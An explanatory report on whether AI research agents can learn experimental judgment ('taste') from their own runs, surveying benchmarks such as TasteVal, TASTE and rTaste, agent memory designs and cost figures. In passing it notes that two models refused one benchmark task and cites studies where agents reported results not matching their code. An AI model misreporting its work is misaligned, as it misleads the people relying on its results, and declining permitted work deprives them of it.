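# AI research agents learning judgment from their own experiments

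## What does it mean for a research agent to learn judgment from its own experiments?

A research agent is a language model with tools that proposes experiments, runs them and interprets the results over many steps. Machine-learning experiments run on computers, so an agent can carry out the whole cycle. It changes part of the recipe for training a small language model, trains the model for a few hours, checks the score and decides what to try next. Agents have become good at writing and running the code but are less good at deciding what to run. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this decision "research judgment" and treats it as a bottleneck, because agents that can execute complex experiments still struggle to find changes that meaningfully improve results.

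Many researchers call this judgment "research taste." *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. It separates taste from implementation, which covers coding, debugging and running the experiment. The benchmark tests only experimental taste, the part that applies after someone else has chosen the problem. The best model tested already outperformed the human experts, though on tasks built to give quick, easily checked feedback.

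People acquire this judgment largely by doing research and seeing the results, and agents might do the same. Each experiment an agent runs can produce an experimental record, which pairs what the agent tried, and in what setting, with the measured outcome, good or bad. An agent learns judgment from its own experiments if accumulating these records improves its later choices. The idea appeals to researchers because human writing, the usual source of training data, contains few such records.

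### What the published record leaves out

Language models learn about science mostly from papers, which present finished results. As *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) points out, papers seldom contain the sequence of decisions that produced those results. According to *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), failed experiments, rejected hypotheses and abandoned approaches disappear when researchers turn months of work into a linear story. The reasons for the researchers' choices are lost too. Each decision to drop or revise an idea carries information about what the researcher considers good work, but hardly any of that information is published.

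Whole studies also go missing from the literature, especially those with null results. *Scaling Science* (2026) cites work by Franco and colleagues, who tracked completed social-science experiments and found that the outcome strongly influenced whether anyone wrote them up. Researchers never submitted many of the null results. If twenty groups try a method and only the two that succeed publish, the literature contains two successes in two attempts, while the method's real success rate is one in ten. A model that learns from this literature will overestimate how often the method works.

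*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives an example from research on solid-state electrolytes, the solid materials that carry ions in some batteries. Specialists know which synthesis routes keep producing unwanted by-products that the published protocol does not mention, and which families of candidate materials several groups have screened and quietly set aside. The paper also cites a study by Ding and Li in which language models in simulated discovery tasks could extend known results step by step but consistently failed to detect anomalies that should have led them to abandon a hypothesis. The paper attributes this to the lack of failures in the training text. That explanation is plausible, but the finding as described is stronger evidence of the weakness than of its cause.

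There is some evidence that learning from failed experiments is useful. *Scaling Science* reports on a model trained on historical records of hydrothermal synthesis (making crystals in hot water under pressure), including failed reactions. The conditions it recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that human experts chose. The model was compared with chemists, not with the same model trained without the failures, so the result doesn't measure how much the failures contributed.

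One remedy is to publish more negative results. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes machine-readable databases of null results that record each experiment's hypothesis, protocol and outcome. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that leaving failures unpublished made sense when finding someone else's failure took more effort than repeating it, and that language models have reversed this. Another remedy is to reconstruct human decisions from the changes saved in Git, the software programmers use to store successive versions of their code. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* uses these changes as a stand-in for the course of a project.

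*What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) defines tacit knowledge as the decisions that someone reproducing a paper has to make and cannot settle from the document alone. Related code or common practice in the field can settle some of them. Others require running the code and examining the results, such as judging from a training log whether an implementation is correct. An agent that runs its own experiments sees these results directly, and its log automatically records failures as well as successes.

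### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), a chapter written for an MIT Press book by two pioneers of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known general argument for this kind of learning. They argue that imitating human data can reproduce many human abilities but probably cannot take a system beyond them in important domains. AI developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. Human data also doesn't contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie outside what people currently understand. Their example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by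 interacting with a proof-checking system.

AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning, which means learning to reach a goal by trial and error. The method uses a policy, a reward and an update. The policy is the rule that picks an action in a given situation. In a research agent, this is the proposer, the model that decides which experiment to try next. The reward is a number that scores the result. Lin and colleagues compute it from the gain *g* = *b* − *ℓ*, where *b* is the validation loss (the error on text held back from training) of a reference recipe and *ℓ* is the loss after the proposed change, so a positive gain means an improvement. A reward computed from the measured result of an experiment is called an outcome reward. The update adjusts the policy to favour actions that scored well. In one common version, the learning algorithm samples several proposals for the same situation,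 subtracts the group's average reward from each proposal's reward, and makes the above-average proposals more probable and the others less so. If four proposals gain 0.03, 0.01, 0 and −0.02, the average is 0.005, and the update favours the first two.

Most language models work in short episodes and carry little or nothing over from one to the next. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from "streams" of experience that run for months or years, as a person's experience does, so that an agent can correct itself over time and take steps that bring no immediate benefit. Research needs this more than most activities do, since a week of experiments may only rule out an explanation.

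Silver and Sutton also propose grounded rewards, which come from the environment. For an agent searching for a stronger material, the reward might combine measurements such as tensile strength from a materials simulator. In much current training, a human expert instead judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences, for example by rating an experiment that a scientific agent suggests. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" and argue that it limits performance, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that the rater undervalues.

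They expect the largest effects in science, where agents would design and conduct experiments in materials science, medicine and hardware design and learn continually from the results. They argue that an agent trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might have treated a physical problem in Newtonian terms, and that no amount of further reasoning in those terms would have taken it beyond Newton. People got past Newton by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their principles in response to the results.

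The chapter proposes a research programme and reports no experiments of its own. Its main example comes from a favourable domain, where a proof checker can definitively check every attempt with little computation. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement-learning systems mastered closed problems with precisely defined rewards but did not go on to master open-ended ones. Machine-learning research falls somewhere in between. Validation loss is an exact number, but each measurement requires a training run. It also covers only part of research judgment. An agent can use it to check whether a change helped, which bears on experimental taste, but not whether the problem deserved the effort.

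### What taste consists of, and how people get it

Oliver Sourbut's May 2025 essay *You Can't Skip Exploration* breaks research output into three factors. Throughput is how many experiments a researcher runs and how fast the data come in. Modelling efficiency is how much general insight the researcher draws from each observation. Exploration quality is how informative the chosen experiments are. An agent raises its throughput by training twice as many models in a week, and its exploration quality by choosing runs that can separate two rival explanations instead of runs whose results would fit both.

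Exploration quality depends in turn on taste and deliberate planning. Sourbut describes taste as a learned feel for the value of information, including the ability to come up with promising proposals and to tell better ones from worse. Planning can improve a proposal but has to start from some sense of what a good one looks like. The essay argues that even the best reasoner, with all existing knowledge, would have to run experiments to learn what nobody yet knows, and that good reasoning would only help it choose better ones.

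This definition does not quite match the outcome reward. An experiment that rules out a family of ideas may be very informative and still produce a gain of zero or less, so a proposer rewarded only for lower loss has no direct incentive to run it. Silver and Sutton's long streams would help in principle, because the agent would benefit later by wasting fewer experiments, but the learning algorithm would then have to trace that benefit back to a run that looked like a failure.

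In Sourbut's account, taste is also specific to a domain. Open-mindedness and the habit of planning for novelty carry over between fields, but a sense of which experiments will be informative in a particular field comes from experience in that field. He compares taste to capital that depreciates, because researchers age or get distracted and, more importantly, because the frontier moves and makes good intuitions obsolete. The frontier moves fast in AI, where a feel for which settings suit a training recipe is of little use once everyone has changed the recipe. An agent in this field therefore has to renew its judgment as well as build it up.

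Human researchers develop this judgment slowly because their feedback is slow and sparse. A badly designed experiment may show its faults within hours or days, but a badly chosen project can take months and a mistaken research direction years. Researchers therefore tend to develop tactical skill well before strategic skill, and they often become confident before they become accurate. A mentor speeds up learning by giving verdicts that the student would otherwise wait months for, and the student learns more from each verdict by predicting it first. Keeping a log, writing down predictions and reviewing finished projects for the causes of their success or failure all help researchers learn more from a small number of cases. Reading papers also helps, though less than it could because the literature shows mostly successes.

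Agents might escape some of these constraints. Sourbut points out that copies of a model can share observations directly, could together see far more experiments than a person sees in a career, and can deliberate at length between experiments. But machine-learning systems have typically needed many more examples than people to learn the same thing, which could make it expensive to train an agent's judgment. Extra deliberation can make up for some weakness in taste, though probably with sharply diminishing returns.

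### One experiment and three places to keep its lesson

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment on Nanochat, a language model with 149 million parameters. Nanochat's standard training recipe already uses an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, called Muon. The experiment tested a variant of Muon and measured the result in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error on text where lower is better. The variant did worse than the standard recipe by 0.036 bits per byte. The 132 Nanochat experiments in the collection took 2,584 GPU-hours in total, or about 20 each.

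In the experimental record, a Muon variant produced a gain of −0.036 on Nanochat, whose recipe already included Muon. An agent can store the lesson from this result in a written memory, in the weights of the model that proposes experiments, or in a model that predicts outcomes.

With a written memory, the agent stores the record as text and rereads it before its next experiment. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system where a separate curator agent turns the code, logs and reasoning from a failed attempt into a short entry with a fixed structure. Research agents must then consult the shared bank of entries, and adopt or reject the relevant ones, before they propose anything new. An agent considering a similar variant on Nanochat would find the failure there and could use its 20 GPU-hours for something else. The lesson is available after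 a single run, a person can read or correct it, and a different model can use it. However, a poorly worded entry can mislead: "Muon variants do harm" would misinform an agent whose recipe does not yet include Muon. The record also leaves the underlying model unchanged, so without the file the model would propose the variant as readily as before.

Training stores the lesson in the proposer's weights. The gain of −0.036 becomes an outcome reward, and the update makes similar proposals slightly less probable in similar situations. One result changes the weights very little, so the method needs a great many results. The proposer acquires a general tendency that it can apply without looking up past experiments, and that may extend to proposals that merely resemble the one that failed. However, nobody can find the Muon experiment in the weights afterwards, or remove it if the measurement turns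 out to be wrong.

The remaining place is a research world model, which predicts the result of an experiment without running it. Wang and colleagues use a language model that takes a description of the setting, the proposed change and the past records, and estimates the gain. In one of their tests, an agent drew up sixteen candidates and ran only the three with the highest estimates. With the Nanochat failure among its records, the world model could give the next Muon variant a lower estimate before the agent runs it.

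These places overlap in practice. In Wang and colleagues' design, the world model reads the records as text, much like a written memory, and training a dedicated world model on them remains a long-term goal. A world model is distinct because it judges proposals rather than making them. Silver and Sutton foresaw all three arrangements. They count adaptation in context and in the weights equally as learning, and they suggest a world model that the agent keeps correcting as results come in. Lin and colleagues combine two of the arrangements by training a proposer with a world model's predictions as the reward.

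### Speed, cost and transfer

Whether an agent can become a good researcher by learning from its own experiments depends first on speed. The time that must pass before one experiment can inform the choice of the next, called serial latency, limits how many rounds of learning fit into a month. Jaffe and Sherburn note that extra GPUs let a researcher try more things in each round, but only extra time adds more rounds. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about the physical world, where a drug trial cannot finish overnight, and they think this may naturally slow AI self-improvement. Experiments on small language models take hours, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from them.

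Cost is a separate constraint, and it is severe when an agent learns by updating its weights. In an example from Lin and colleagues, each experiment trains a model of 486 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and takes about 45 GPU-hours. A modest course of reinforcement learning, with 100 updates, 32 research situations per update and 8 proposals per situation, requires 25,600 experiments. Training one proposer this way would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. A written memory costs far less to fill because it can use a single result, and a world model lowers the cost by replacing most of the runs.

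Transfer is the hardest of the three to establish. An agent that keeps notes on a problem and finds a better solution to it has a useful memory of that problem. To show judgment that transfers, the agent must also choose better experiments on problems it has never worked on. Lin and colleagues check for this by training the proposer on one set of tasks and testing it on another.

The Muon experiment shows how transfer can fail. Wang and colleagues also gave the records from four other settings to a simple statistical method, which predicts that a new experiment will turn out like the most similar past ones. Most of the similar changes had helped elsewhere, so the method predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte for the variant that did harm. A language model with no records predicted a loss of 0.035, which was almost exactly right. Across all the Nanochat test cases, though, a language model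 that read the records ranked the candidate experiments better than one that did not. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.71 with the records and 0.57 without them, where 1 would be a perfect match. The simple method scored −0.17 with the same records. Past results carried over when the system using them could account for the difference in setting.

That test used only small models, but the difference between settings that matters most to AI developers is model size. Developers try out ideas on small models because experiments on large ones cost too much. An agent's experience will therefore come mostly from experiments on small models, while the most expensive decisions concern large ones.

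## How good is the research judgment of current systems?

In late 2026, the best model outperforms human experts at choosing experiments when it gets a clear score after each one, but it and its closest rivals show little skill at picking the most valuable experiment in advance. These findings come from tests that measure judgment separately from coding skill. Researchers either give the coding to a second, fixed agent or ask a model to assess ideas without running anything. In most benchmarks of AI research, the same agent chooses each experiment and builds it, so an agent that trains a better model than its rival may have chosen better experiments or may only have written code with fewer bugs.

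### Separating the researcher from the coder

Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work in TasteVal between two agents. The Researcher, which is the system under test, reads the task, describes an experiment in words and later reads a report of the results, but it cannot write or run experimental code. The Coder, which is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment on a single H100 data-centre GPU. Human experts also take the Researcher's role under the same conditions, and the Coder is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

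This only works if the Coder adds no judgment. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder must mark the experiment as failed instead of filling the gap. Its report may contain measurements but no explanations or suggestions. Two other models enforce these rules, one by checking each description and the other by checking each report.

The eight tasks include selecting training data, fine-tuning models and defending them against adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that solutions cannot leak into training data, but they publish one task they did not use. The Researcher must choose 500 million tokens (fragments of words) from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A fixed script then trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the nine languages, weighted equally. The pool holds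 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the scarce Zulu text, how strictly to filter the plentiful Mandarin, and which question to test first.

Each run allows up to 40 hours of GPU time within 120 hours of elapsed time, and the Researcher runs one experiment at a time. It receives scores on a validation set during the run, but a hidden test set determines its final grade. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt on each task became the baseline.

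### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the agent needs to reach it. The score used is the lower of their two final scores. If the expert takes all 40 hours to reach its final score and the agent passes that score after 20, the agent's multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If the agent takes 40 hours to reach a final score that the expert reached in 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25x.

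A multiplier of 2x therefore means reaching the same result in half the time on the same hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers across runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so 2x on one task and 0.5x on another average to 1x. They also compare final scores directly, regardless of how much compute each run needed. In the example, the model's final score is 1.5 times the expert's.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, has a compute multiplier of 2.30x, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The table shows selected results.

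| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human attempt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
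| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 has an interval that lies wholly above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to attempt one task, but excluding it for every model barely changes either one's results. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure.

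The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. The two rates can differ because progress slows within a run. If an expert needs many hours for the last small improvement, a model that finishes only slightly higher may have passed the expert's final score much earlier. Opus 5.5, for example, finishes 14% above the expert but needs less than half the compute to match the expert's final score. The faster doubling matters to forecasters who treat taste as a multiplier on compute, but it measures how quickly models reach results that experts can also reach, rather than how good the models' final results are.

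Giving the coding to another agent doesn't seem to have hurt the models' performance. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its multiplier was 0.80x, statistically indistinguishable from its 0.84x as a Researcher.

### How the models get their results

The strongest models win by combining and adapting known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model with web access to label 540 final submissions by originality. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe, "composed" ones combine published components in a new way, and "modified" ones change the structure of at least one component. An "invented" submission would need a structural component absent from the literature, and they found none among the 540 submissions or roughly 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

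Neither the models nor the human experts submitted any inventions. Of the human submissions, 72% were composed, 20% tuned and 8% modified. The absence of inventions therefore doesn't show that models lack something the experts displayed. Forty hours on one GPU may favour adapting what already works.

Models and experts work differently. The experts proposed about 49 experiments per run, while Opus 5.5 proposed about 24. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, whereas Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment. Fable 5.1 also seldom abandoned an idea partway through and rarely repeated a run to check for noise. Models can evidently beat the experts' scores even though they lack some of the experts' good habits.

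More thinking between experiments helps, as Sourbut expected. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58x at low reasoning effort to 1.29x at the maximum. In another variant, the model had to keep generating tokens during an experiment until it reached 200,000 or the experiment finished. It then often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop a run. On the six tasks in this comparison, the variant was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 at maximum effort, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement.

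Better foresight could also save compute. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. They measured error relative to the typical change between consecutive scores in that run. Predicting that each score will equal the previous one gives an error of 0.61, while random variation in training and scoring alone accounts for at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, but their error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year. The compute multiplier has risen much faster, so its rise probably has other causes as well.

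### Limits of TasteVal

TasteVal lets the Researcher measure its progress unusually well. Scoring typically takes under ten minutes and adds little noise, and the validation data resemble the hidden test data. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks so that the Researcher knew a hidden score existed but not how to compute it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14x to 0.057x. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts they were measured against could see the scores while working.

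Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often assembled public datasets to match its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing what to measure is part of research judgment, and in the standard tasks that choice is already made for the Researcher.

Every task also fits on one GPU, while AI companies run many experiments at once on far larger clusters. And the Researcher never decides whether a problem is worth solving. Other features of the setup may make the models look less capable than they are. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to optimise the software around the models, and an average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

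### Judging ideas before running them

Models appear weaker on tests where they must judge research in advance. In *TASTE*, a benchmark Anthropic published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer, across 92 comparisons. Models agreed with the researchers about 41% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Only the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored measurably above chance. Human experts have an estimated accuracy of 77%.

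The human figure of 77% applies only to comparisons that a confident expert found clear. Ten researchers rated proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Their initial preferences agreed with those of other researchers just 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. On a random pair of proposals, two experts might agree little more often than chance.

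Even so, some of the models' errors came from biases rather than differences of opinion. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite being warned not to. On 18 pairs of proposals prompted by the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

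*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested models' judgment of their own ideas against experimental results. Six models, including Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper. Each model worked once alone and once as a team of copies of itself. Before any experiment ran, the models ranked their proposals and estimated the chance that each result would pass a threshold they had set. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, and three AI auditors assessed the results.

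In 38% of cases, the experiment a model ranked first was the one the auditors valued most. Picking at random would have matched the auditors 20% of the time, but picking the experiment the model wrote down first did about as well as using its ranking. Models tended to write obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly that order. Their forecasts beat a simple base rate. However, a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five proposals, forecast the outcomes about as accurately, so the original agent gained no measurable advantage from reading the code and searching the literature.

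The proposals themselves were often useful. The auditing models judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. For one paper on faster text generation, all eight attempts by the four larger models opened with the same check of the same argument. Kanke did not compare the models with human researchers, who might rank their own ideas just as poorly. Two of the three auditing models were also being tested.

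*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with whole research communities. The researchers gave models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and measured how similar the proposals were to papers published in 2026. The human level was the similarity of the 2026 papers to one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas.

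The models often found the same problems as the researchers but chose different methods. For example, one 2026 paper addressed the time large models lose fetching components kept in slower memory. Its method trains the model to reuse recently loaded components. An AI-generated proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which components to fetch next.

An idea that differs from what researchers publish may still be good, so Zhong and colleagues also had eleven reviewers rate 192 documents without telling them which came from models. The models' proposals scored nearly as well as human papers on presentation (58 against 63 out of 100) but much worse on expected success (50 against 71). Proposals unlike any human paper scored lowest, which suggests that few of them were good ideas that researchers had missed. However, the reviewers recognised 86% of the proposals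 as AI-written, which may have affected their ratings. The study also used mostly smaller or cheaper models, so it doesn't show what the strongest ones would do. Similarity to published work is also a poor guide to quality, since Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model tested, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings.

### Judgment during real research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) examines decisions in the middle of an investigation. Anthropic searched sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as diagnosing why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments where the researcher had gone down an unproductive path. It gave models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude model, given how the session ended, judged whether the human's step or the model's was better. Opus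 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

The rise is informative because every model faced the same moments, but 64% doesn't mean the model has better judgment than Anthropic's staff. The moments were selected because the researchers had chosen poorly, so the comparison leaves out the times they chose well. The judge also belongs to the same family as the models it assessed. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like-for-like and that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

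Agents also need judgment to decide whether they have enough evidence for a conclusion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) presents two case studies, which Kanke cites as evidence that agents make this decision poorly. Two cases are too few to show how common the weakness is. Kanke also cites studies in which agents often failed to complete experiments or reported results that did not match their code.

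### Learning taste from citations

Models that score low on such tests may still be able to learn to judge ideas. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers would receive more citations. They built about 720,000 pairs, matching papers by field and period, and used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a leading general-purpose model. On papers from 2025, which appeared after the training period, its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%.

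Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to teach a second model to propose ideas. This model writes several follow-up ideas for a paper, the judge compares them in pairs, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In an earlier benchmark, *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), models rank finished papers, and citations are again the measure.

This differs from the learning Silver and Sutton describe. Citations are real consequences, but they record how a community received other people's work. The model that proposes ideas never runs an experiment, so it is never corrected when an attractive idea fails. Its reward is a model's prediction of how researchers would respond, which resembles the prejudgement Silver and Sutton warn about. The pairs come from papers that researchers chose to release, so failures missing from the literature are also missing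 from the training data. The great advantage is low cost, since hundreds of thousands of labels already exist and nobody has to pay for training runs to get them.

### Why the results diverge

Differences between the models explain some of the disagreement. *IdeaTaste* used weaker systems, and *TASTE* appeared before Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But *rTaste* included the three highest-scoring models on TasteVal, and their rankings still had no clear benefit.

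A more important difference is that the Researcher in TasteVal gets feedback. If it pursues a bad idea, it loses an hour or two, sees the score and tries something else. Over more than twenty experiments, it can make up for mediocre first guesses by interpreting the results well. *TASTE*, *rTaste* and *IdeaTaste* all require a judgment before any result is available. Multipliers were lower when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score, which is weak evidence that feedback helps.

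The tests also differ in what counts as a right answer. TasteVal uses a measured result, while *TASTE* uses the preferences of ten researchers who often disagreed with each other. A low score on *TASTE* may therefore reflect poor judgment or only different preferences. The claim that current models have expert-level taste is well supported only for choosing experiments on a fixed problem with a reliable score. Models appear weaker at choosing problems and judging untested ideas, but the measurements of those skills are less reliable.

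None of these scores shows where a model's judgment came from. It might come from papers and code in the training data, reinforcement learning on other tasks, or records of earlier experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that taste may be improving as a by-product of general progress, and that AI companies may not yet be training for it directly. Within a TasteVal run, the Researcher learns from its own experiments, and newer models keep learning for longer. After the first 30 GPU-hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. But every run starts afresh, so the model can't use what it learned in earlier runs.

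## Does remembering past attempts make an agent a better researcher on the next problem?

An agent that remembers its earlier experiments usually gets started faster on a new problem but does not reliably reach a better result. Few studies have tested this directly, because most research agents use their memory for one problem and then discard it.

Within-problem memory helps an agent only on the current problem, while cross-problem judgment helps it choose better experiments on new ones. A good final score isn't enough to distinguish them. If an agent runs 100 experiments on a training recipe and the loss falls steadily, the agent may have become better at choosing experiments, or it may have kept every change that happened to work without its choices improving.

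Researchers can test this by deleting the agent's saved solutions, giving it a different problem, and comparing it with a fresh copy of itself. If the experienced agent starts with better experiments, it has learned something that carries over. The solutions have to be deleted because an agent with a working training script can submit a decent first result within minutes without any judgment about which experiments to run. Both copies also need the same budget, since an agent that makes five times as many attempts will usually score higher even if its choice of experiments is no better.

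### Memory that serves one problem

Two well-known systems, AIDE and AlphaEvolve, show how memory works within a single problem. AIDE arranges the versions of its solution in a tree and alternates between improving the best version and debugging versions that failed. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a database of programs with their scores and has a language model write variations on them. It divides the programs into separate populations so that one early success does not crowd out every alternative.

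Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) is much simpler. An agent edits the script that trains a small language model on one GPU, runs a short experiment and checks the validation score. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it reverts to the previous version and tries something else.

None of these systems changes the weights of the language model that proposes the experiments. The search leaves behind a better program and a log of attempts, and without the log the model is no better at research than it was before. Keeping the log might help, but most of its entries describe one piece of code. Knowing which learning rate suited one training recipe is little help in making a different kind of model more private or more robust.

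Remembering earlier attempts at the same problem can still help an agent guide its research sensibly. Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, describe a Claude agent that ran more than 70 experiments to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk over rough ground. Many early runs froze. The agent simulated fewer robots at once, which delayed the freezes but didn't prevent them, so it ruled out scale as the main cause. It then varied the terrain and traced the freezes to boxes and stair-like shapes. It also shifted effort away from a training method that had repeatedly failed to make progress on the terrain. In the best run, the robot lasted to the end of 97% of its trials.

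A person chose the broad topic of most phases, and every experiment involved the same robot. The discovery about boxes and stairs would help anyone using that simulator with similar terrain. But it is a fact about the simulator, and an agent could use it in the next project without having become any better at finding such causes.

Even within one problem, a stored lesson may never reach the agent that needs it. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that wrote summaries of past attempts for later workers on the same task. On one programming-contest problem, the summary copied the first line of each worker's report. That line was always the same statement about verification, so the memory contained nothing useful until the agent noticed the problem and copied the line describing the change instead.

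### Comparing search strategies

If richer memory made agents better at choosing what to try, agents with more elaborate memory should find better solutions. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 machine-learning tasks from areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning. Six agents used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor. Each agent attempted every task three times, with 100 experiments per attempt. The agents differed only in how they used earlier results to decide what to try next.

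Each agent's score was its improvement over a baseline solution, as a fraction of the full range of the task's measure. The AI Scientist v2, which searches a tree of ideas and keeps a written journal, came first with an average of 0.193. Autoresearch scored 0.192, even though it builds only on its current best version. AIDE scored 0.178, and OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, scored 0.151. The AI Scientist v1 and a tree-search agent called AIRA both scored 0.132.

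Zou and colleagues think the best strategy depends on how often small changes help. Autoresearch can accumulate gains when many small changes help, but it gets stuck when few do, because it discards any change that doesn't bring an immediate improvement, including one that might have led to a better result later. They built an agent that starts like autoresearch and explores several branches once progress stops, and it scored 0.208. However, they designed it after seeing the other agents' results and tested it on the same 18 tasks. Its lead of 0.015 is also small, since repeated attempts by one agent at the same task often differed by more.

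Agents that improved early tended to finish higher. Neither the variety of solutions an agent tried nor the number of tokens it used was measurably related to its final score. Zou and colleagues removed each agent's own code editor and some supporting parts to make the comparison fair, which may have hurt some agents more than others.

FML-bench holds out test data to guard against solutions that work only on the validation set. It doesn't hold out any problems, though, and every attempt starts afresh. The scores therefore measure how well each agent uses its memory within one search, but they don't measure whether the agent learned anything that helps in the next.

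### Training the model during the search

A search can also change the model itself. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), an open model with about 120 billion parameters keeps training while it works on a single problem. In each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 solutions, a program scores them, and the learning algorithm updates the weights. A run costs about $500. On a contest problem that called for fast GPU code, the method produced a program that ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry.

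Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, because the trained model will face many situations. Here a thousand bad solutions do no harm if one sets a record. The algorithm therefore gives each attempt the weight

*w* = e^(*βR*) / mean of e^(*βR*),

where *R* is the attempt's reward, *β* controls how strongly the best attempts dominate, and the mean covers all attempts from the same starting point. Leaving aside a term that keeps the model close to its original weights, attempts with *w* above 1 become more probable. For the earlier example's gains of 0.03, 0.01, 0 and −0.02, a *β* of 100 gives weights of about 3.36, 0.45, 0.17 and 0.02, so the update favours only the best proposal, where subtracting the average favoured two.

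The method also stores earlier solutions and chooses which to build on. It judges each by the best result that has come from it, and gives a bonus to solutions it has rarely tried.

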